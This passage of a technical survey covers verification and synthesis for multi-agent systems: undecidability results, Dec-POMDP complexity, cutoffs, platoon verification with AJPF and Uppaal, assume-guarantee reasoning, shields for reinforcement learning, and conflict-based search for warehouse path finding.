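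The difficulty is to enforce a correct recitation with a temporal formula. A formula can compare symbols a fixed distance apart, but a configuration can grow to any length, so the formula can't compare one configuration with the previous one from the same agent. It can compare what A and B output at the same moment. The specification therefore has three parts:

1. After its signal, each agent recites the first two configurations correctly, followed by strings that at least have the form of configurations.
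2. If one agent recites a configuration while the other recites its direct successor, their next two configurations must be related in the same way.
3. Both agents eventually output a symbol that means "M has halted".

The table shows what happens if B's signal comes one configuration later than A's. For simplicity, all configurations have the same length here.

| Time slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
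| Agent A | C1 | C2 | C3 | must be C4 |
| Agent B | not started | C1 | C2 | C3 |

Suppose A's program recites C1 to C3 correctly but makes a mistake in C4. With the timing in the table, A is one configuration ahead of B in slot 3, so the second rule requires A to be exactly one ahead in slot 4 as well, which the mistake violates. A doesn't know when B started, so it has to recite C4 correctly every time in case B is one configuration behind. The same argument applies to B and to every later configuration, so both programs must recite the true run of M to satisfy the first two rules. If M halts, the run is finite, and a finite program can recite it and then output the halting symbol. If M never halts, no correct recitation reaches that symbol, so no programs satisfy the specification.

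The argument fails if A can see B's signal, because A then knows when B cannot expose a mistake and can output anything at those times. Building on this observation, Finkbeiner and Schewe showed that synthesis is decidable for exactly those arrangements of agents that have no information fork, which is a pair of agents that each receive information from outside that the other can't deduce. A quick calculation on the connection diagram shows whether there is a fork. Even without one, their algorithm's running time is a tower of exponentials, with one more level for each additional program.

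The criterion applies only to agents whose programs are still unwritten. A ring of five processes with links in both directions has a fork, but the fork disappears if one of the two processes involved already has a fixed program. In hybrid planning, a central coordinator doesn't remove a fork between two agents below it, because each can still have information that the other lacks. But if only the coordinator's program remains to be written, there can be no fork and the problem is decidable.

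Robots in a fleet often run the same software. *Symmetric Synthesis* (Ehlers and Finkbeiner, 2017) proves that requiring this can make a decidable synthesis problem undecidable. Its example is a chain in which one process receives the outside input and passes a signal to the next. Ordinary synthesis is decidable for this chain because the first process has all the information the second has. The problem becomes undecidable when both must run the same program, which has to work in either position without information about which one it occupies. If all processes can see all the inputs, the symmetric problem is decidable again, but solving it takes time exponential in the number of processes.

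### Whether communication removes the problem

These results still hold when agents can read each other's outputs. Finkbeiner and Schewe extend the proof to this case with a specification that makes each agent encrypt its recitation using a key that only it receives.

Synthesis can also be undecidable when processes can send unrestricted messages but some get lost. Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries*, study two processes that send each other everything they know in every round, where at most one of the two messages can be lost. They prove that synthesis is still undecidable in this setting and have checked the proof by computer.

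In each round, either both messages arrive, or only the first process's, or only the second's. A process that receives a message can't tell whether its own got through. After r rounds there are 3ʳ possible delivery patterns, which form a chain in which any two neighbouring patterns look the same to one of the processes. The proof stores the counters of a simple computing machine along this chain, representing the value c by marking a fraction 3⁻ᶜ of the patterns. Each process's growing uncertainty about what the other has received is therefore enough for the proof, and the environment doesn't need to question the processes separately. As in Dima and Ţiplea's result, the specification is a safety property.

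Bollig and colleagues also show that, for patterns of message loss that a finite automaton can describe, synthesis is decidable exactly when the two processes can repeatedly reach agreement within a bounded time. Acknowledgements can make synthesis decidable. If at least one message arrives in each round and both processes immediately learn which ones did, they can agree in a single round. The theorem covers only two processes, but it suggests that designers should care more about whether agents can reliably reach a common decision within a fixed time than about how much they tell each other. A central step that approves plans is one way to do this, as long as its replies arrive.

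### Missions of limited length

Planning is decidable when the length of a mission is limited, as it is in practice. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) determined how much computation this planning requires in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. Their model, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, has a finite set of states, probabilities for how joint actions change the state, a reward for each joint action, and a separate observation for each agent. A local policy specifies an agent's action for every sequence of observations it might have made so far. The question is whether some joint policy, with one local policy per agent, earns an expected reward of at least K within T steps.

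For one agent that sees the whole state, this problem can be solved in polynomial time. It is PSPACE-complete for one agent with a partial view, and NEXP-complete for two or more agents with different partial views. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Unlike PSPACE, NEXP has been proved larger than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Bernstein and colleagues therefore concluded that the problem with two or more agents has no polynomial-time algorithm, and that solving it exactly probably takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

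Even very short missions have an enormous number of possible policies. Suppose two agents each have two possible observations and two possible actions at every step. Over three steps, each agent can have 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories, which gives 2¹⁴ local policies per agent and about 268 million joint policies. Over five steps, there are about 2 × 10³⁷ joint policies.

In the hardness proof, two agents again answer questions separately, this time about a tiled floor. Coin flips choose two positions on a large grid, and each agent sees only its own position and names a tile for it. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position or incompatible tiles for neighbouring ones. Since neither knows the other's position, they can be sure of losing no points only if both have memorised the same correct tiling of the whole floor. For a grid 1,024 squares wide, 40 coin flips are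 enough to choose both positions, so a short mission can require a plan that covers more than a million squares.

In this model, one planner with full knowledge of the rules works out both policies in advance, so centralised planning doesn't avoid the difficulty if the agents can't share their observations during the mission. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier classes of the problem, two of which can be solved optimally in polynomial time. It also finds that adding communication doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class studied, although it can improve the agents' performance. Without a limit on the mission's length, the problem is undecidable even for one agent with a partial view.

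### An unknown number of agents

So far the number of agents has been fixed. A warehouse operator would prefer one proof that covers fleets of any size, since the fleet may grow. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can provide such proofs in general, even for finite-state agents whose programs are already written.

A team of n agents can simulate a Turing machine as long as the computation fits on n cells, and it stops if the computation needs more. The property "the team never reports that the machine has halted" therefore holds for every n exactly when the machine never halts. A model checker can decide whether the property holds for any particular n, but because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can decide in general whether it holds for every n.

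Some classes of system have a cutoff, a team size such that if a property holds for every team up to that size, it also holds for every larger team. Suppose that identical robots share a corridor, and that every rule in their program permits a step only if all the other robots are in certain states, such as outside the corridor. If two robots in a team of 50 can collide, they can collide in the same way without the other 48, because removing robots can't block any step. The cutoff for collisions between pairs is therefore two, so checking two robots is enough for a fleet of any size.

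The argument depends on both the rules and the property. If a robot may enter only when another robot signals to it, deleting the signalling robot could make entry impossible. Deadlock needs a separate argument, because three robots may be waiting for each other in a circle, and removing one would free the rest. The AWS enactors don't meet the condition either, because one enactor changes records that another then acts on.

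Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio, who developed cutoff methods for multi-agent systems, studied robot swarms in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015). In their model, any number of robots follow the same simple protocol, and they aim to establish whether a property emerges once the swarm is large enough. They applied their procedure to the beta algorithm, which is meant to keep a swarm together. Under this algorithm, a robot that loses contact with a neighbour turns back if too few of its other neighbours are still in contact with the one it lost.

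Constructing agents for teams of any size is undecidable as well. Ehlers and Finkbeiner point out that studying small teams can still rule out a solution, because if no program works for a team of three, none works for teams of every size.

### What the theorems leave open

A problem is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every instance correctly, but engineers may still be able to verify a particular system, or a large class of systems. Undecidability theorems don't strictly apply to a physical robot, because its memory and lifetime are finite. Bernstein and colleagues' lower bound, however, holds even for finite missions. That bound also concerns the worst case, and the systems that engineers build may be much easier than the tiling puzzles used to prove it. For example, SPIN searched the model of the Remote Agent's software in seconds.

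There are several ways to obtain answers despite the theorems. One is to order the agents by how much they know, so that each can deduce everything that those below it observe. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, showed that ATL\* is decidable for such agents, even with perfect recall. The order may also change during a run. According to *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015), synthesis remains solvable for agents that can send messages in any direction, if they work in phases that always leave them in some order. Such an order suits a chain of command better than a group of equal robots that each see a different part of a building. Ferrando and Malvone mention that making all the agents' actions public also makes the problem decidable.

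Other methods sometimes give no answer. Bounded synthesis searches for programs with at most n states, where the user can raise n step by step. The search eventually finds suitable programs if they exist, but it may run forever if they don't. The method works whether or not there is an information fork, and *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) recommends it for finding small programs. Ferrando and Malvone's procedure looks for parts of a model in which the agents can see everything relevant, solves the problem there, and uses ordinary model checking for the rest. Any yes or no answer it gives is correct, but it does not always give one.

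*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) uses a nuclear reactor to illustrate when a limited search gives an unknown answer. A search limited to 100 steps can confirm that the reactor eventually cools if it does so on every path within those steps. Otherwise the answer is unknown, because the reactor might still cool later. The search can also find a violation of the property that the reactor always stays cool, but it can't prove that there will never be one.

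Jamroga and Kurpiewski relax the goal by accepting strategies that may not guarantee success. Their algorithm first finds a strategy that would work if the agents could see everything, then repeatedly reduces the number of cases in which the strategy prescribes different actions for situations that look the same to an agent. In experiments on models where each agent confused only a few states with one another, the algorithm found strategies that guarantee success and that other methods consistently missed.

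Dantas and colleagues compared how the computing resources needed by several methods depend on the number of agents. They also compared the sizes of multi-agent systems that researchers had reported for language-model agents.

| Method | Effect of more agents | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor that applies rules to each action | Not tested beyond one agent | Milliseconds per rule |
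| Model checking of one agent's plan | Does not apply | Plans of 5 to 30 actions |
| Model checking of several agents together | PSPACE-complete | None |
| ATL when agents see everything | Polynomial in the explicit game structure | None |
| ATL with partial views and perfect recall | Undecidable | None |
| Check of a fixed workflow graph | Single-agent workflows only | 5,000 nodes in under a second |
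| Probabilistic check of a model learned from past runs | Not tested beyond one agent | Two application areas |

Every reported result concerns a single agent. The two multi-agent studies in the survey each modelled the whole system as one state machine, without treating the agents as separate decision-makers. The gap between theory and practice is therefore mostly untested for language-model agents, and the theorems do not yet limit this work.

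### Checking one joint plan

Checking a plan avoids most of these difficulties because it is a much smaller problem. If 20 robots submit timed paths of 100 steps each, comparing all 190 pairs of robots at every step takes 19,000 comparisons. Checking each path separately would take 2,000 tests, one for each position, but would not find collisions between robots. Verifying the robots' programs could require searching up to 10⁴⁰ joint positions.

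The checker has all the paths, so the result doesn't depend on what each robot could see while planning. It also doesn't depend on how the planners work, so the checker can test plans from a neural network as easily as those from a conventional program. But each check covers only one plan, while a proof about the programs covers every plan they can produce. Checking also doesn't make a good plan easier to find. If the checker rejects every proposal, the robots stay safely where they are and never reach their goals.

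Its advantage shrinks gradually as timing becomes less certain. If each robot may be up to five steps late at any moment, the checker has to compare each position on one path with up to 11 on the other, which takes at most 209,000 comparisons in total. If delays have no limit, it has to compare every position on one path with every position on the other. This takes only 1.9 million comparisons, but the check then rejects any two paths that share a cell, and few warehouses could operate without paths that cross.

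To cross safely under unlimited delays, robots must wait for one another. If the joint plan specifies which robot goes first at every crossing, the check remains easy, because a deadlock can occur only if the required orderings among the plan's 2,000 steps form a cycle. If the robots decide who goes first as they meet, state explosion returns. With 20 robots and 100 possible stages for each, there are again up to 10⁴⁰ combinations to check. Comparing pairs of robots is also no longer enough, because three robots can be deadlocked in a cycle even though no two of them would be stuck on their own.

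Plans that branch are harder to check for a different reason, which is that a robot's possible paths can double with each yes-or-no observation. If each robot makes one observation, the team has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible joint outcomes. Collisions involve only two robots at a time, so the checker can still cover them all with 76,000 comparisons (190 pairs of robots × 4 combinations of paths × 100 steps). With ten observations each, a robot has 1,024 possible paths, and the number of comparisons rises to about 20 billion. The checker can make fewer comparisons by recording only which cells each robot might occupy at each step. It will still find every collision, but it may also report some that can't happen, such as one that requires two robots to find the same door open and closed. For the general policies that Bernstein and colleagues study, in which every action may depend on the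 entire history of observations, their method of evaluating a single joint policy can take exponential time.

Replanning adds little computation. If one robot changes its path, the checker has to compare the new path with the other 19, which takes 1,900 comparisons. But another robot may change its path after the check and before the first one sets off, so the result applies to a joint plan that no longer exists. The slow enactor at AWS failed in the same way when it relied on an old check. To prevent this, the system must either check and approve a plan in one indivisible step or confirm at the moment of approval that no other plan has changed. A proof that this approval step works correctly concerns programs rather than plans, and it must cover every order in which the robots' requests can arrive.

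## Road convoys, where agent code and timing are verified separately

In a road convoy, or platoon, a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow at short distances under their own control. These vehicles decide what to do as requests and messages arrive, rather than submitting finished routes that a checker could compare, so a verifier has to examine the programs that make the decisions. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, checked one vehicle's program with one tool and the timing of a whole convoy with another, then argued that the two results together cover the full system.

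### Joining and leaving

A vehicle joining in front of vehicle X goes through the steps below. The distances come from the first version of *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016).

1. The vehicle asks the leader for the place in front of X.
2. The leader checks that the convoy has room and that nobody else is joining or leaving, then tells X to drop back.
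3. When X reports a gap of about 17 metres, the leader sends the joining vehicle its agreement.
4. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand.
5. The vehicle switches on automatic speed control and closes up. Within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, it switches on automatic steering and reports to the leader.
6. The leader tells X to return to the normal gap of about 5 metres.

To leave, a vehicle asks the leader for permission, drops back to the maximum gap and returns control to its driver, who changes lane.

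Joining and leaving are each safe alone, but the two can fail in combination. Suppose one vehicle drops back to leave while the vehicle behind it drops back to let a newcomer in. If the first vehicle leaves before the newcomer arrives, the convoy has one very large gap, and closing it could cause a crash with the newcomer. The leader prevents this by handling one request at a time. This is a form of hybrid planning, since each vehicle chooses its own actions but needs central approval to join or leave.

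### Why neither model is enough alone

Conventional controllers keep each vehicle in its lane and at the right distance. Kamali and colleagues left these controllers to control engineers and verified the agent above them, which decides when to send a request, start a lane change or switch on automatic control. They wrote the agent in Gwendolen, a programming language in which an agent has explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A plan is a rule with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. One rule applies when the vehicle has the goal of joining the convoy and believes it has the leader's agreement, but doesn't yet believe it has changed lane. The agent then sets speed and steering to manual, starts the lane change and waits until it believes the change has succeeded. The agent selects its plans from a fixed library of such rules.

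AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, runs the actual code through every combination of messages and sensor reports that a model of the surroundings allows. For a follower with 28 beliefs, 12 goals and 14 actions and messages, it generated 1,396 states. The check took about 12 hours in the 2016 version of the study and about 20 minutes in the 2017 version, although the later paper's conclusion gives 12 hours for some properties. Three such followers could have 1,396³, or about 2.7 billion, joint states, and checking them would take more than 70 years even at the faster rate. AJPF also has no clocks, so it can't show that a vehicle joins within a given time.

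Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata, can check a model of the whole convoy. A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that limit when each step may happen. The convoy model represents each agent only by the messages and commands it receives and sends. Because the model leaves out the agent's beliefs and goals, it can't distinguish a vehicle that changes lane because it has permission from one that changes lane for another reason just after permission arrives. The second vehicle might change lane without permission next time. Kamali and colleagues also wanted certification evidence about the code that drives the vehicle, and a Uppaal model only describes that code.

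### Two checks and the argument that joins them

The method divides the requirements into φₐ, which concerns the agents' beliefs and decisions, and φₜ, which concerns timing and coordination. For two vehicles, A₁ and A₂ are the agent programs, V₁ and V₂ are the vehicles with their surroundings, and C is the communication between them. A prime (′) marks a simplified version, ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies". The theorem has three premises:

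- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ

If all three hold, so does the conclusion about the full system:

V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₐ ∧ φₜ

AJPF checks the first two premises. The simplified vehicle and communication models have no time limits, so a message that must arrive within three seconds in C may arrive at any time in C′. Removing the limits only adds possible runs, so a property that holds in all runs of the simplified models also holds in the runs that the time limits permit. Each property in φₐ concerns only one agent's beliefs and actions, so it stays true when the other vehicle joins the model, provided that C′ already allows every message the other vehicle might send.

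Uppaal checks the third premise, with each agent program reduced to its inputs and outputs. Kamali and colleagues assume that an agent's reasoning takes negligible time, so this reduction doesn't affect the timing. Separate verification works only if no requirement combines an agent's reasoning with timing. For example, neither check could verify the requirement "Within five seconds, the follower believes that the convoy has dissolved."

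An algorithm reduces the agent by removing the internal beliefs and goals from the 1,396 states, deleting the 650 that are then empty, and merging equivalent ones, which leaves 174. Further merging reduces these to 34. The researchers then built the 29-location Uppaal automaton from this result by hand, because the two tools divide an agent's work into different steps. The argument therefore depends on this manual translation. If the automaton omitted a message that the program can send, the timing results might not apply to the program.

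| Checked on | Property | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code | A vehicle that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane | Safety |
| Agent code | A vehicle that asks to join and receives agreement eventually starts to change lane | Liveness |
| Agent code | A vehicle that never believes it has changed lane never switches on automatic speed control | Safety |
| Agent code | A vehicle that never believes it is close enough never switches on automatic steering | Safety |
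| Agent code | A vehicle that wants to leave never switches off automatic control without permission | Safety |
| Convoy model | When a vehicle has agreement to join, the vehicle making room has already done so | Safety |
| Convoy model | A request to join is always followed by the other vehicle making room | Liveness |
| Convoy model | A completed join takes 50 to 90 seconds, and a completed departure 30 to 50 | Safety |

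Uppaal took under three seconds to verify the properties of the convoy model, which had a leader and three other vehicles. It was this fast because the leader accepts one request at a time, which leaves few interleavings to search. This rule also prevents dangerous combinations of joining and leaving. A longer convoy needs a new check, since the study doesn't establish a cutoff.

The time bounds are harder to assess. The model allows 5 to 15 seconds for changing a gap and 15 to 25 seconds for changing lane. A departure involves one of each, which adds up to 20 to 40 seconds, but the verified interval is 30 to 50 seconds. The model presumably contains a further delay that the paper doesn't list.

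Both checks assume reliable communication, which is their most serious limitation. The verified program has no procedures for keeping a convoy safe when messages are late, or for dissolving it when they stop arriving. Kamali and colleagues report that adding these procedures makes the state space so large that AJPF can't verify any property.

In an early version of the study, the model of the surroundings also wrongly reported that every lane change the agent requested had happened. The agent had no rules for a failed lane change, but AJPF couldn't detect this because lane changes never failed in the model. The researchers noticed the problem in a driving simulator. V′ left out some runs of V, so the theorem's argument for carrying results over to the real vehicle didn't apply.

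### Assume-guarantee reasoning

The agent check relies on assumptions about what the other vehicles will do. Assume-guarantee reasoning states such assumptions explicitly and then proves that the other vehicles meet them. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨P⟩ means that component C keeps promise P as long as its surroundings satisfy assumption A. For a leader and one follower, the rule is:

If ⟨true⟩ Leader ⟨P⟩ and ⟨P⟩ Follower ⟨φ⟩, then ⟨true⟩ Leader ∥ Follower ⟨φ⟩.

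Here "true" stands for no assumption. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second. The follower takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 20 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 70 metres to stop. Let φ be "the follower never hits the leader" and let P be "the leader never brakes harder than 4 m/s²".

1. To prove ⟨true⟩ Leader ⟨P⟩, the verifier examines only the leader's software and shows that it never commands harder braking.
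2. To prove ⟨P⟩ Follower ⟨φ⟩, the verifier examines only the follower's software. Under P, the leader needs at least 50 metres to stop, so it is enough to show that the follower always keeps a gap of more than 20 metres.

The rule then gives φ for the pair without a search of their joint states. If the leader had not promised to limit its braking and could brake at 8 m/s², it would stop in 25 metres and the follower would need a gap of more than 45 metres. The promise therefore allows a much shorter convoy, but the leader has to keep it even when an animal runs onto the road. Delivery-drone operators depend on similar promises about which volumes of airspace their flights will stay in.

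The rule extends to a chain of vehicles in which each relies on the promise of the one before. It can fail if the assumptions form a circle. Suppose that the leader opens a gap only after the follower signals, and the follower signals only after the gap opens. Both of these statements are then true:

- ⟨F signal⟩ Leader ⟨F gap⟩
- ⟨F gap⟩ Follower ⟨F signal⟩

The vehicles wait for each other forever, like the robots in the corridor, so it would be wrong to conclude that the signal and the gap will eventually come. Circular reasoning can also fail for safety properties. Let φ now be "no vehicle leaves while another joins". Any vehicle satisfies φ if φ is assumed to be true, so both premises hold trivially even if one vehicle leaves just as the other joins.

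One remedy is to order the agents so that each relies only on promises already proved. Another is to let each assumption refer only to the past, so that each vehicle must keep its promise at step t + 1 if the other has kept its own up to step t. If both promises hold at step 0, then by induction they hold at every later step. This works for safety properties, because a run that violates one has a first moment of failure. A run that violates "the gap eventually opens" has no such moment, so the two waiting vehicles need an order, for example one with a leader that opens the gap without waiting for a signal.

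### Verifying what an agent believes

Guarantees about braking still concern the physical world, which no model covers completely. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) therefore argue in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that it is most important to verify that an agent never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe. They replace the requirement G ¬bad with G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes".

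There is a strong case for this change, because any guarantee about the world depends on assumptions about sensors, machinery and people, which a detailed model can hide from its users. An agent has a finite number of choices, so a model checker can supply it with every combination of perceptions, and the result holds however the world behaves. The new requirement also suits software that replaces a human operator, because it helps establish whether the software would make the same decisions as a person with the same information. Anyone who wants a conclusion about the world can add the necessary assumptions afterwards, as separate premises.

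Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that searches a nine-square grid for a person buried under rubble. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To prove that the robot actually finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the robot and the person might never be in the same square at the same time.

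They then added a second robot to lift the rubble. In the following statements, Bₛ refers to the searcher's beliefs and Bₗ to the lifter's.

- G (Bₛ found → F Bₛ sent), which AJPF checks on the searcher's program
- G (Bₛ sent → F Bₗ received), an assumption about communication
- G (Bₗ received → F Bₗ free), which AJPF checks on the lifter's program

Together they imply G (Bₛ found → F Bₗ free), which means that if the searcher believes it has found the person, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. This avoids searching the two programs together, but the conclusion is only about what the lifter believes. When the researchers made the lifter keep working until its sensors reported that the rubble was clear, they could no longer prove that it would ever believe the person was free, only that it would form the intention to free the person.

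A vehicle with a false belief can satisfy every verified property and still be dangerous. For example, a follower that wrongly believes it has changed lane may switch on automatic speed control in the wrong lane. Dennis and colleagues accept this and say their guarantees concern a system's decisions rather than its effects. Guarantees about decisions are a reasonable minimum for safety, but they need separate evidence that the agent's beliefs are usually true.

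Disagreement between agents is harder to rule out, since each may have good grounds for its belief. Suppose the convoy's leader gives up waiting for a newcomer and tells X to close the gap, but the message withdrawing the newcomer's permission is late. The leader believes nobody is joining, while the newcomer believes the gap is still reserved. Both act safely according to their own beliefs, but the newcomer can collide with X. The requirement G (B agreed → gap_open), where B refers to the newcomer's beliefs, would exclude this. Checking a single agent can't establish it, because it connects one vehicle's belief with another's position. The convoy model includes a similar property, but it assumes reliable communication and so doesn't cover late messages.

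### Winikoff's case against relying on proof

Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, argues that formal verification alone is too narrow a way to gain confidence in agents. The paper's example is a robot that collects rubbish on a grid. Winikoff first proves informally that the robot always finishes, using a measure of the remaining work. Every action except moving reduces this measure, and the robot never moves twice in a row.

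Winikoff then ran the program with beliefs that differed from the world. When the robot believed that a dirty square was clean, it finished and left the rubbish there. When it believed that a clean square was dirty, it kept trying forever to pick up rubbish that wasn't there. Another robot could cause this failure by clearing a square that the first remembers as dirty, even if each robot works perfectly alone. The proof relied on the unstated assumption that the robot's beliefs matched the world.

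The wider argument is that verification checks a program against its specification, while most harm has other causes. Winikoff cites Donald MacKenzie's analysis of about 1,100 computer-related deaths up to 1992. Poor interaction between people and computers caused more than 90 per cent of them, physical faults about 4 per cent, and software bugs no more than 3 per cent. These figures probably understate the importance of software errors for autonomous vehicles, because people then made most of the decisions that such vehicles now make. The argument still applies to the convoy, where a person changes lane by hand and simulation exposed a fault that model checking had missed.

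Winikoff recommends combining proof with testing, since testing can't cover all the behaviour of flexible agents that run at the same time. This is compatible with the approach of Dennis and colleagues, which states explicitly the premises that testers need to examine. Kamali and colleagues did some of this testing by running their verified program in a simulator and on small outdoor vehicles.

### Shields for vehicles that learn

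The convoy's agent consists of rules that a model checker can analyse, but many newer controllers learn their behaviour by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A shield blocks any action after which safety could no longer be guaranteed and lets the learned controller choose among the rest. Engineers compute the shield from a model of the system and a safety property, so they don't have to verify the learned controller. The shield also works during training.

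Computing a single shield for a whole convoy leads to state explosion. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead compute a shield for each car using assume-guarantee reasoning. In their model, each follower chooses once a second whether to brake, coast or accelerate, and must keep the gap ahead between 0 and 200 metres. A middle car can't guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and bring it to an uncontrolled stop. To avoid circular reasoning, the rearmost car's shield assumes nothing about the others, the next car's shield assumes that the rearmost car won't hit it, and so on towards the front.

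Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars with a maximum gap of 200 metres, but stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. Computing one car's shield for the same gap took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for all nine followers in a convoy of ten. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

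The shielded cars never broke the safety rule in evaluation, but they kept larger gaps. Their best score for total gaps over time, where lower is better, was 26,435, against 16,854 for the best controller trained without a shield. That unshielded controller drove so close to the car ahead that it risked crashing. But shielding doesn't always reduce performance. In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, where lower scores are also better, the shielded controllers scored 172 and the best unshielded ones scored 291.

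The researchers had to choose the promises by hand, and their method requires an order. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes both restrictions. It starts with an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. Joining and leaving a convoy have the same structure. If each shield must allow for anything the other agent might do, both agents must always choose 0. If one agent promises to choose 0, the other can safely choose 1.

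A contract in their method consists of one promise from each agent. The algorithm certifies all the promises together:

1. It checks that the promises jointly imply the safety requirement.
2. It takes all joint states in which no agent has broken its promise.
3. It looks for a set of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination of these actions leads back into the remaining states. If a state has no such sets, the algorithm deletes it.
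4. It repeats step 3 until no more states disappear. If the initial state remains, the contract is safe.

The circular assumptions are sound by induction over time, since the agents start in a remaining state and every permitted action keeps them in one. The agents can then stay safe without communicating, as long as each can work out its permitted actions from what it observes.

In one of the six test environments, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through. Without a guarantee that the other two will hold the doors open, a shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways. In three of the environments, including this one, separate shields built without assumptions about the other agents couldn't enforce the safety requirement.

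For a three-car convoy, the algorithm considered 12,001 contracts and certified 22. This automates much of the search for promises, but certification covers the joint states, so state explosion is again a problem, even before training begins. The convoy, with two controlled followers and gaps of at most 20 units, was also much smaller than that of Brorholt and colleagues. Ordering the agents is therefore still valuable for large groups, and circular contracts are most useful where no order exists.

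*VACS* (2026) describes a similar method for agents that reason and exchange messages. Each agent's shield assumes that messages from the others satisfy declared conditions. The guarantees apply only if all agents act in lock-step rounds, so they would not cover the AWS enactors, whose failure began when one fell behind the others.

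## Warehouse robots, whose separate paths pass one conflict check

Unlike convoy vehicles, warehouse robots that carry shelves to packing stations can submit complete paths before they move. A central check then compares the paths and sends some back for replanning, which makes this a clear case of hybrid planning. Comparing the paths is quick, but finding a good set that passes is harder, as is keeping the result valid when a robot runs late.

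### The problem and its two collision rules

Multi-agent path finding (MAPF) is the problem of moving several agents to their goals without collisions. Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*, define it on a graph, such as a warehouse floor divided into cells. Each robot has a start cell and a goal cell. In each time step it either moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. If pᵢ(t) is the cell of robot i at time t, the paths of any two robots i and j must obey two rules:

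- They never occupy the same cell at the same time: pᵢ(t) ≠ pⱼ(t).
- They never swap cells: pᵢ(t+1) = pⱼ(t) and pⱼ(t+1) = pᵢ(t) are never both true.

Without the second rule, two robots could drive through each other between time steps. A robot may still enter a cell in the same step that another robot leaves it. Some versions of the problem forbid this, which matters when robots run late, because the first robot may still be in the cell when the second arrives.

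A solution's score is the number of steps each robot needs to reach its goal and stay there, added up over all robots. Finding a solution with the lowest score is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every instance.

### Conflict-based search

Sharon and colleagues' algorithm, conflict-based search, never searches the joint positions of all the robots. It works as follows:

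1. Plan a shortest path for each robot as if the others didn't exist.
2. Merge the paths and go through them step by step until two robots conflict. If none do, return the paths.
3. Make two copies of the set of paths. In one copy, forbid the first robot to be in that cell at that time. In the other, forbid the second robot.
4. In each copy, replan only the robot with the new constraint.
5. Take the cheapest copy not yet examined and return to step 2.

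The copies are the nodes of a tree. Sharon and colleagues class the algorithm as centralised because one program has all the information. In the terms used here, its structure is hybrid because each path comes from a separate search, which uses no information about the other robots except a list of forbidden cells and times.

Three robots move on a grid of three by three cells, with coordinates (column, row). Robot A goes from (1,2) to (3,2), B from (2,1) to (2,3), and C from (1,1) to (1,3). Each has one shortest path, a straight line of two moves.

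| Node | New constraint | Cost (A + B + C) | First conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | A and B are both in (2,2) at time 1 |
| Left | A may not be in (2,2) at time 1 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | A and C are both in (1,2) at time 1 |
| Right | B may not be in (2,2) at time 1 | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 | none |

In the left node, A's cheapest option is to wait one step at its start, but C is about to enter that cell. In the right node, B waits instead and nobody is in its way. The two nodes cost the same, and the algorithm breaks ties in favour of fewer conflicts, so it returns the right node:

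| Robot | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,2) | (2,2) | (3,2) | (3,2) |
| B | (2,1) | (2,1) | (2,2) | (2,3) |
| C | (1,1) | (1,2) | (1,3) | (1,3) |

If the search had examined the left node first, it would have split that node into two nodes of cost 8 and then returned to the right node.

The proof of optimality rests on two observations. First, a node's cost is never higher than that of any collision-free solution that obeys its constraints, because each robot's path is the shortest its own constraints allow. Second, branching never loses a collision-free solution. At most one of the two robots can be in the disputed cell at the disputed time, so every such solution obeys at least one of the two new constraints. Every collision-free solution therefore remains available under some unexamined node whose cost is no higher than the solution's. Since the algorithm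 always takes the lowest-cost node, the first one without conflicts gives a solution with the lowest possible cost.

### The price of many conflicts

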